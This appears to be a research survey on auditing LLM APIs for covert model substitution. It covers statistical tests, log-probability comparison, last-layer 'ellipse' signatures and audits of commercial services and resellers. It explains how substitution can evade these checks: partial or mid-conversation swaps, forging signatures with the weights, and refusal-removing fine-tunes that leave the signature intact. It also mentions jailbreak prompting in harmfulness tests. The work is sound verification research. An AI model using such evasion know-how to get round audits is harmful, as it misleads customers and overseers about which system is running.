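A provider might serve the claimed model most of the time and a cheaper one for the rest, choosing at random. Let R be the substitute's distribution and s the share of answers that come from it. The endpoint's distribution is then

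Q = (1 − s)P + sR.

MMD² is the squared distance between the average features of two distributions, which for the Hamming kernel are the token frequencies at each position. Mixing moves the endpoint's averages only a fraction s of the way from P to R. Therefore

MMD²(P, Q) = s² × MMD²(P, R).

With 10% substitution, the squared discrepancy is 1% of its value under full substitution. When the two sides are the same, the random error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the smaller discrepancy. A test that needed 250 answers from each side would need about 25,000. The factor is 25 for 20% substitution and four for 50%.

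Cai and colleagues found the same in experiments that mixed answers from Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with answers from their 8-bit versions. The MMD test could detect the 8-bit versions when they supplied all the answers, but when they supplied only 20%, its power fell to about 5%, which is no better than the false alarm rate.

### Ranking answers one at a time

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a different test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor has the reference copy answer the same prompt 100 times, then scores every answer. To score an answer, the auditor uses the reference copy to rank the possible next tokens at each position from most to least likely, and notes the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of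 unlikely words scores high.

The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers, as a number between 0 and 1. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall anywhere. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread:

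ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. For four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the auditor finds 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 instead, ω² is about 0.51. Chance alone would produce a value above 0.46 less than 5% of the time, so the auditor would reject the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each test by its average power as the share of substituted responses went from zero to 100%, so even a very good test would score somewhat below 1. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. Neither could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Against hidden system prompts designed to make the model ignore its safety training, the rank test scored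 0.86 to 0.90. The institute would want to catch that kind of change, which leaves the weights untouched.

The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial formatting. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%. The auditor sends ordinary questions, each only once, so a provider would also find it harder to recognize the audit and use the claimed model for those queries alone. But the auditor has to run the reference copy locally, which rules out closed models unless the developer shares the weights.

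### Counting answers that don't fit

The hundredfold increase in sample size for 10% substitution applies to tests that compare averages over a whole batch. A test that looks for individual answers the claimed model would be very unlikely to write may not need such a large increase. Among 200 answers with 10% substitution, about 20 come from the substitute. If half of those are very unlikely to have come from the claimed model, and the claimed model almost never writes such answers itself, the auditor has about ten telltale answers to find.

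*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests each returned answer using the claimed model's weights. It calculates the surprisal of every token, the negative logarithm of its probability under that model, and subtracts the average surprisal of the model's own writing at that point. It then adds up the differences over the answer and divides by their standard deviation. The result, z, should be near zero if the claimed model generated the answer.

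Suppose that at each of 30 positions the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. An answer from that model will contain about three of the rarer tokens on average. An answer with seven of them has a z of 2.43, and one with eight has a z of 3.04. API-TAIL counts an answer as atypical if its z is above 3.

A higher temperature would also make the claimed model's own answers more surprising. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the z scores of the whole batch sum to about zero. This step, called temperature alignment, removes a shift that affects all the answers together. The substitute's answers usually still stand out, because they contain words to which the claimed model assigns low probability in context at any reasonable temperature.

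Finally, the auditor must decide how many atypical answers to tolerate. Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations they considered legitimate, with different temperatures, a default system prompt, penalties for repeating words, and quantized weights. For each configuration, they simulated many honest audits and found the number of atypical answers that only 5% of the audits exceeded. They used the highest of these numbers as the threshold, which was between five and eight for 200 answers.

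They tested this on 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. They classed these endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. To measure power, or how often the test detects substitution, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from the claimed model. With 10% of answers substituted and 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges, plus a few minutes of computing on one graphics chip.

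So Cai and colleagues' result is a limit on the MMD test, not on text-only testing in general. The substitutes were different, though. Cai and colleagues mixed in an 8-bit version of the same model, whereas Mei and colleagues mixed in different models. The closest of those was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, and it was the hardest to detect:

| Source of the Qwen3.6-27B answers | Length of answers | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
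|---|---|---|---|
| Outside provider | up to 30 tokens | 33% | 62% |
| Outside provider | up to 400 tokens | 69% | 93% |
| Developer's own platform | up to 30 tokens | 42% | 71% |
| Developer's own platform | up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% |

Even when a quarter of the long answers came from the developer's platform, the test's power never exceeded 7%. The same model was easy to detect through one service but almost undetectable through another, so how a provider serves the substitute can matter as much as which model it is. Mei and colleagues did not test a lightly fine-tuned copy of the claimed model, which would probably be even harder to detect because most of its answers would look normal when judged against the original.

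When the MMD test and the rank test were given the same list of legitimate configurations to tolerate, both had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. A threshold loose enough to allow any reasonable temperature also allows a small amount of substitution. Without temperature alignment, API-TAIL's power also fell to zero in three of its four main tests.

Tolerance also makes this test miss some changes. Endpoints with 4-bit weights generally passed when answers were short, which is a problem if the auditor wants to catch quantization. A list that is too short can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%.

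### A cheap test for resellers

An auditor without the weights can use the developer's official service as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for relays, which are resellers that pass customers' queries to other companies' models. The test uses five questions that each ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. The auditor asks the official service each question 1,000 times and records how often it gives each answer, then asks the relay each question 50 times.

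For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. Suppose the official model answers A in 600 of 1,000 replies and B in the rest, while the relay answers A in 20 of 50. If both answered A at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate from the combined data would be 59%, or about 29.5 of the relay's 50 replies. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Here it is 7.9, which gives a p-value of 0.005.

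The auditor then combines the five p-values. Miao and colleagues convert each p-value p into tan[π(0.5 − p)], take the average, and convert that back into a single p-value. Small p-values get a lot of weight, so one question can be enough to reject even if the other four don't distinguish the two models. For example, if one question gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.025, which is low enough to reject at the 5% level.

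Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models. When they examined four claimed models more closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The test was far more accurate than Bruckner's threshold on one-word answers, but it compared each endpoint with answers collected under the same settings, and every substitute was an entirely different model.

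Miao and colleagues found that the test often rejected the right model when they changed its system prompt, output format or sampling settings. Under moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1% of the time. Under minor changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time. A rejection therefore shows that the relay behaves differently from the official service, but the auditor still has to find out why.

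The auditor can also use the counts to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute model. To do this, the auditor calculates which substitute and which mixing proportion would make the relay's answers most probable. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error was six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, another text-only method that estimates this share. It uses a small pilot to predict how many queries the audit will need, so an auditor can judge beforehand whether a useful test is affordable.

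### Conversations that change hands

All the tests so far compare answers to isolated prompts, but people mostly use these models in conversations. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied what happens when one model takes over a conversation that another began. A relay has a financial reason to switch to a cheaper model partway, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens.

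A model substitution is harder to detect when it happens partway through a conversation, because the second model picks up the first one's style. Tian trained a classifier to recognize models from their replies and set its false alarm rate at about 5%. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran a whole conversation under the name of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier detected the substitution in 97% of cases. When DeepSeek took over after four turns by the real Sonnet, the detection rate fell to 72%. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. The effect was much smaller when the first model was GPT-6.1 Sol.

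Training the classifier on such handoffs helped only a little. Detection rose to 83% for DeepSeek and 62% for Haiku, but stayed at 55% for MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data.

To find the cause, Tian rewrote the first four turns and left the next request unchanged. Having a third party restate the earlier replies removed a large part of the effect. Rewriting them in a third model's style shifted the new replies toward that model instead. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation, so direct copying doesn't explain this. This is good evidence that models imitate the style of the preceding text, which means a fingerprint depends partly on the conversation.

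Tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. When Tian compared answers given late in a conversation with reference answers from new ones, a test using random-number questions flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. The MMD test rejected each of nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

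Tian's remedy, called Lineup, is to give the reference copy the same history. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the whole conversation so far to the official model four times and gets four reference replies. A classifier scores all five replies for how much they resemble the claimed model's writing. Leaving ties aside, the relay's reply gets the value

u = (number of reference replies with a lower score + V) / 5

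where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low u means that the reply looks less like the claimed model than the model's own replies do.

A single turn gives only weak evidence. Even if the substitute's reply always comes last, u is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so it falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Lineup combines several turns by summing −2 ln u. With four turns, the total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time if the relay serves the claimed model. Four turns with a u of 0.1 each total 18.4 and raise an alarm, although none of them would be convincing alone.

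The main test used Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, in six pairings with cheaper substitutes. Lineup had a false alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of the substitutes after four turns. The 16 reference replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet and 12 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol. A variant that applied the MMD to numerical representations of the replies detected every substitution, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the same history, and the auditor has some freedom in choosing the statistic.

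Lineup still loses power when the relay substitutes only some of the replies. In tests on open models, it detected about 35% of cases after eight turns when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute, and 78% when half did.

The choice of score also determines which changes the test flags. With the classifier's score, Lineup mostly did not flag changes in temperature, an added system prompt or 8-bit weights. With a score based on the probabilities that the claimed model gave to each reply, it flagged a change of temperature in every conversation. A customer who only cares which model answers would want the first score. The institute might prefer the second because it wants to know about changes to the model it approved, but it would have to investigate more alarms caused by harmless changes.

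The reference replies also have to be collected around the same time as the relay's. When Tian collected them two to four days later, Lineup flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations, probably because the official service had changed. This is a problem for the institute, because the company it wants to check may run the only official service. The institute would then need its own reference copy to run during the audit, as it would for the rank test and API-TAIL. If it had given the weights back, it could still use the MMD test or Miao and colleagues' test with answers stored during the inspection, but only on the prompts it had recorded.

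## What do output probabilities reveal that text does not?

The equality tests above work from text, so they need many answers to detect a small difference between two models. An auditor with log-probabilities may need far fewer. Suppose the claimed model starts its answer to some prompt with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and a substitute does so 58% and 42% of the time. An auditor who counts answers needs about 9,500 from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% false alarm rate. An auditor with log-probabilities can detect it with one query if the readings are precise enough, because the log-probability of "yes" is −0.511 for the claimed model and −0.545 for the substitute.

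Log-probabilities also cover tokens the model didn't choose, often the 20 most likely at each position. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that the top few scores alone can reveal image details unrelated to the question.

### Comparing log-probabilities with a reference copy

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can run the endpoint's text through the reference copy and compare its log-probabilities with the endpoint's, token by token. The hardware and software differences that affect greedy decoding also affect these numbers. Cai and colleagues ran the same weights under two software packages and on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the A100, and the log-probabilities differed slightly. Even in this controlled setting, the first few tokens were unstable, and batching on a commercial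 service may add more noise. They concluded that log-probabilities were the best software-only evidence available but not accurate enough to rely on. They did not measure how often the comparison detects a substituted model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with the noise by averaging. When they repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average. Their test sends the same short prompt to both sides several times, asks for one token of output, and averages the log-probability of each token that appears in the lists. The test statistic is

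S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two sides' averages for token i. In the "yes" and "no" example, the gaps are 0.034 and 0.049, so S is about 0.041. A permutation test then shows whether noise alone would produce a value that large.

The sensitivity test used 290 versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. Across all the alterations, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test on text. It could detect one step of fine-tuning on one example. Testing an endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

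All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one of the models, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. To change a model's behavior noticeably, a provider would probably train for longer than that or use larger steps.

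The more serious difficulty for the inspecting institute is that its reference copy might run on different equipment from the company's. Chauvin and colleagues didn't have this problem because they ran the original and altered models on the same software and type of chip. Averaging doesn't remove a constant difference between two sets of equipment, so the test can't distinguish a change of equipment from a change of model. The institute could run its copy on several kinds of hardware and accept any gap no larger than the differences between them, but it would then miss the smallest changes to the model. Comparing an endpoint with its own earlier answers partly avoids this problem. It can reveal a change since the first measurement, but it doesn't establish that the endpoint was running the inspected model at that first measurement.

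### A subspace fixed by the last layer

With enough log-probabilities, an auditor can also recognize a model by the geometry of its outputs, without knowing the prompts. The last layer of a language model receives a hidden state h, a list of d numbers that the earlier layers have computed. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

ℓ = W h

The entries of ℓ are raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Every possible ℓ is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so all the model's logit vectors lie in the same d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space. In Llama 3 8B, the vocabulary size v is 128,256, but the hidden state size d is only 4,096.

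Services report log-probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference. The log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

and the subtracted term is the same for every token. If the auditor subtracts the average log-probability from each entry, the result is the same as subtracting the average logit from each logit. These centered scores also lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions.

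Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, x and y. Its last layer gives the tokens the scores

A = 2x, B = −2x, C = y, D = −y.

If x is 0.6 and y is 0.8, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 52.7%, 4.8%, 35.3% and 7.1%, and their log-probabilities are −0.64, −3.04, −1.04 and −2.64. Subtracting the average log-probability, −1.84, from each gives back the centered scores 1.2, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.8. For every prompt, the scores of A and B add up to zero, as do those of C and D. An output with centered scores of 1.0, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.8 must therefore have come from another model.

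*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that an outsider could learn this subspace by collecting about d complete outputs. Services returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, but some let users add a bias to chosen tokens, so an outsider could recover the rest over many queries. In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which spanned between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count.

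The subspace also helps an auditor work out what has changed, which an equality test can't do. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but stay in the same subspace, the last layer is probably unchanged, and the cause may be a new system prompt or fine-tuning of earlier layers. If the subspace moves, the last layer has changed. In a test on one small open model, an output fitted the subspace of the training checkpoint that produced it, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after.

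The weakness is that anyone who has learned the subspace can adjust another model's outputs to lie in it.

### From a subspace to an ellipse

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a second constraint that is much harder to copy. Nearly all current language models normalize the hidden state just before the last layer, usually by dividing it by its root mean square. This leaves its direction unchanged but gives it a fixed length. In the toy model, suppose the length is 1, so that x² + y² = 1. The possible hidden states then form a circle, and the last layer stretches this circle into an ellipse:

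(A/2)² + C² = 1

The output above passes, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A forger who knew only the subspace might offer the scores 1, −1, 1 and −1. These add up to zero in the right pairs, but 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so they aren't on the ellipse. In a real model, the circle and ellipse become a sphere and an ellipsoid in d dimensions. Some models also learn scaling and offset terms, which change the ellipsoid's shape and position. To check an output, the verifier reverses the last layer's calculation and sees whether the resulting vector has the right length.

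The 2025 experiment used four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. The researchers first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces, as a forger would. The outputs were still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that had produced them. The check also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

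### How much a forgery costs

An ellipse in a plane has five unknowns: two for its center, two for the lengths of its axes and one for its tilt. Five outputs are therefore enough to determine it. In d dimensions the number is

d(d + 3)/2

which is 8,394,752 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 4,096 outputs for the subspace. With fewer outputs, whatever new point the forger picks, some ellipse fits everything collected so far and misses that point. The forger also has to pay for the queries. The following estimates use OpenAI's prices from September 2025, and the last row assumes that the service charges as much as GPT-4 Turbo:

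| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most about 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger then has to fit an ellipse to the outputs by solving about d² equations in d² unknowns. The work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, or d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipse of a model with a hidden size of 64. They timed the fitting in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn that this figure is only meant to give a sense of scale.

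The number of outputs needed and the fitting time grow polynomially, as fixed powers of the hidden size d. Doubling d multiplies the number of outputs by about 4 and the fitting time by 64. In a good cryptographic signature scheme, the work required for every known attack grows far faster with key length, so a modestly longer key makes forgery infeasible. Here, a forger with more money or better hardware could overcome a larger hidden size. For a hidden size of 8,192, d⁶ is about 3 × 10²³ operations. Constant factors could raise that a lot, but developers already use more operations than this to train large models. Memory may be the bigger obstacle, since the best method for fitting needs space for about d⁴ numbers, or tens of petabytes.

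There is a mathematical proof for the number of outputs needed but not for the computing time. Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to produce new points without fitting the ellipse, but they say they can't rule one out. Faster algorithms could also reduce the exponent for some kinds of fitting, though not below 4.

Forging the ellipse is difficult only for someone who doesn't have the model's weights. A relay that claims to resell a closed model doesn't have them, so it would struggle to pass off a cheaper model's outputs as the closed model's. But the company that the institute wants to check has the inspected model's weights and can get the ellipse directly from the last layer, so it could disguise a substitute without this difficulty. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model.

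### What a missing or matching signature means

If complete, unmodified outputs don't lie on the inspected model's ellipse, something has changed in the last layer or in the way the service reports its scores. The change may be harmless. For example, a service that applies a constant temperature to the log-probabilities scales the whole ellipse. A verifier can recognize this because every output then misses the original ellipse by the same amount.

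The signature check depends only on the last layer and the normalization just before it, so a match doesn't show that the rest of the model is unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which come earlier in the model. A provider could remove a model's refusals that way without changing the ellipse. A hidden system prompt wouldn't change it either, and quantization usually wouldn't, because providers generally leave the last layer at full precision. An institute that checked only the ellipse could therefore pass a model whose behavior had changed completely, so it would also need to compare the log-probabilities themselves.

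To check the signature, the institute would need to keep only the last layer's matrix, not the whole model. For Llama 3 70B, that matrix has about one billion of the model's 70 billion numbers. A developer could also give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check outputs without seeing the prompts or the rest of the weights.

The signature is much less useful to an owner looking for stolen copies, because it is easy to erase. If a thief's fine-tuning changed the toy model's third score from y to 1.1y, the output above would give 0.6² + 0.88² = 1.13 and fail the check. Altering the reported scores would also make the check fail. A match would be strong evidence that a suspect service uses the owner's last layer, but a service could fail the check and still be running a stolen copy.

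Partial outputs weaken the check further. Suppose an endpoint reveals only the difference between the log-probabilities of A and C. On the toy model's ellipse, this difference lies between −2.24 and 2.24. A difference of 3 would rule the model out, but a difference of 1 would be consistent with many other models. The same problem arises when a real service returns 20 log-probabilities from a model with thousands of hidden dimensions, so its outputs can rule out a candidate model without being able to confirm a match.

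### Which services return log-probabilities now

The most capable closed models mostly don't return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, but notes that support differs between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in October 2026, developers can use the option only with reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow developers to turn reasoning off, so neither can return log-probabilities. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and, according to OpenAI's model guide, GPT-6.1 Terra.

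The documentation isn't always reliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that several GPT-5 models returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting for the top 1 to 20 tokens, though a newer version of the page says the available parameters may differ by model. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in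 the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the change was intended and that the 3.x models no longer return them. Anthropic returned no log-probabilities when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

Open-weight models are easier to check, but only through some services. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, including endpoints for Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Most returned 20 log-probabilities per token, and a few providers returned five or eight. The terms of access can also change. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive.

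Withholding log-probabilities may not hide them completely. In tests on open models, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered exact scores from the chosen tokens alone. Their method works only if users can add biases to tokens, a feature the provider can remove.

An outsider checking an open-weight model can often choose a service that returns log-probabilities and compare them with those from a reference copy. For the leading closed models, an outsider usually has only text. If the provider allows reasoning to be turned off, the outsider can get log-probabilities, but only for a configuration that many customers don't use.

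## What have audits of commercial services found?

Researchers who tested commercial endpoints have flagged a large share of them, but the providers aren't necessarily dishonest. A provider may knowingly sell one model under another's name, which is fraud. It may serve the right model in a cheaper form, such as a quantized one, without telling customers. Or it may run the right weights with a different template, temperature or system prompt and not know that its answers differ. An auditor needs other evidence, such as prices and the provider's disclosures, to tell these cases apart.

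### Open-weight models on established services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their equality test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, which served the 8-billion- or 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They asked every endpoint to continue Wikipedia fragments, and also gave the 8-billion-parameter models coding problems and general instructions. They set the false alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repeats detected a difference from the reference copy. Each test cost at most 93 cents.

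They flagged 11 endpoints:

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Chance can't explain 11 flags at that false alarm rate. The true number of altered endpoints may be higher, because the results depended on the prompts. Amazon's Llama 3 8B passed the test on Wikipedia fragments and code and failed only on general instructions, which the researchers never gave to the 70-billion-parameter models.

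Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B had the largest deviation in the audit, at a distance of 0.03 from the reference copy, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cause may be a temperature setting rather than a different model, because the test is very sensitive to temperature. In one published example, three Perplexity continuations of a passage about a book all gave the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's continuations varied. A provider that ignored the requested temperature of 1 and used a lower one would produce this pattern.

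Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimization that changes answers. Fireworks mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar queries, and Together.ai mentioned quantization, though it passed every test. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together.ai, but none of the companies saw the results before publication. The other flagged companies had disclosed nothing that would explain their results, so undisclosed optimizations or configuration differences could be responsible, and nothing in the audit points to fraud.

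Bruckner found similar variation on OpenRouter in July 2026, using one-word answers. Of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance was 0.716, between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B, compared with a median of 0.463 between different models. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service, although Microsoft has no obvious reason to substitute another model.

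Bruckner describes these as statistical differences and does not allege fraud, because updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could cause them. Bruckner also looked for providers that replayed stored answers, which would produce unvarying replies almost instantly, and found none. Providers ignored the instruction to turn reasoning off in 14 combinations of model and provider, and Bruckner excluded the affected replies. Together, Bruckner's and Parikh's audits suggest that established services mostly run the model they name, though not always in the same form.

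### Unofficial resellers

The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services they call shadow APIs, which sell access to closed models in places where the developers don't offer it, and which don't disclose the source of their answers. They started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences and checked which services the papers' code called. Of the 92 projects that called language models through a service, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for the same service addresses and eventually found 17 resellers in the code of 187 papers. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

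The researchers chose three of these resellers for detailed tests, based on their popularity, accessibility and range of models. All three sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave 24 endpoints. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested these endpoints with the MMD equality test and with LLMmap, after adding newer models to LLMmap's catalog. They also compared benchmark scores and response times with those of the official services.

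LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) to a model other than the one on sale. It matched another three to the right model, but at an unusually large distance. The 11 failures differ a lot in what they suggest:

| Model sold | Model that LLMmap matched | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-Chat | A small open model (GLM-4 9B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B) | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | A stronger or newer model from the same company | 4 |
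| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of DeepSeek V3 | 1 |

The best evidence of fraud concerns one reseller's GPT-4o-mini, for which it charged 9% more than OpenAI. LLMmap matched the endpoint to Qwen2.5 7B, and the endpoint failed the equality test on both benchmarks tried. It also scored well below the official GPT-4o-mini on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B themselves, it scored 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The two models were less than two points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a customer who checked only that benchmark would probably not have noticed a swap.

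The evidence is less clear for the two GPT-5 endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4 9B. Their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's, which is hard to believe of a 9-billion-parameter model. GLM-4 9B was the nearest model in LLMmap's catalog but still a poor match, so the resellers may have been running a capable model that wasn't in the catalog, or switching between several models. The equality test also rejected both endpoints, so their answers differed from GPT-5's, but the evidence doesn't establish which model wrote them.

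Saving money doesn't explain the four matches to stronger or newer models. A supplier might have redirected an old model name to a newer model, or LLMmap might have confused two related models. Suppliers may have turned off reasoning on the DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints, to cut costs or by mistake.

To check the tests, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. For the equality test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. LLMmap's catalog contained all three substitutes, so this check provides little evidence of its accuracy in cases like the GPT-5 endpoints.

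The equality test rejected 40 of 66 comparisons on the resellers' endpoints. Passing the test was weak evidence that a reseller's service matched the official one. One reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below the official service on AIME, but the test found no difference between them on the same problems.

Even a correctly identified model could perform much worse through a reseller. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model scored about 37% there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% on Google's own service. On a legal benchmark, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. All three resellers' versions agreed with the official service on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the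 medical questions, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or default setting.

Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower and sometimes higher through resellers than on the official services. The researchers sent harmful requests using known jailbreak methods and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers, so testing only through a reseller would have underestimated the risk. With another method, GPT-5-mini scored twice as high through one reseller as on the official service, but both scores were low (0.04 and 0.02). An institute that evaluated a model through a reseller could easily publish findings about a different system from the one it named.

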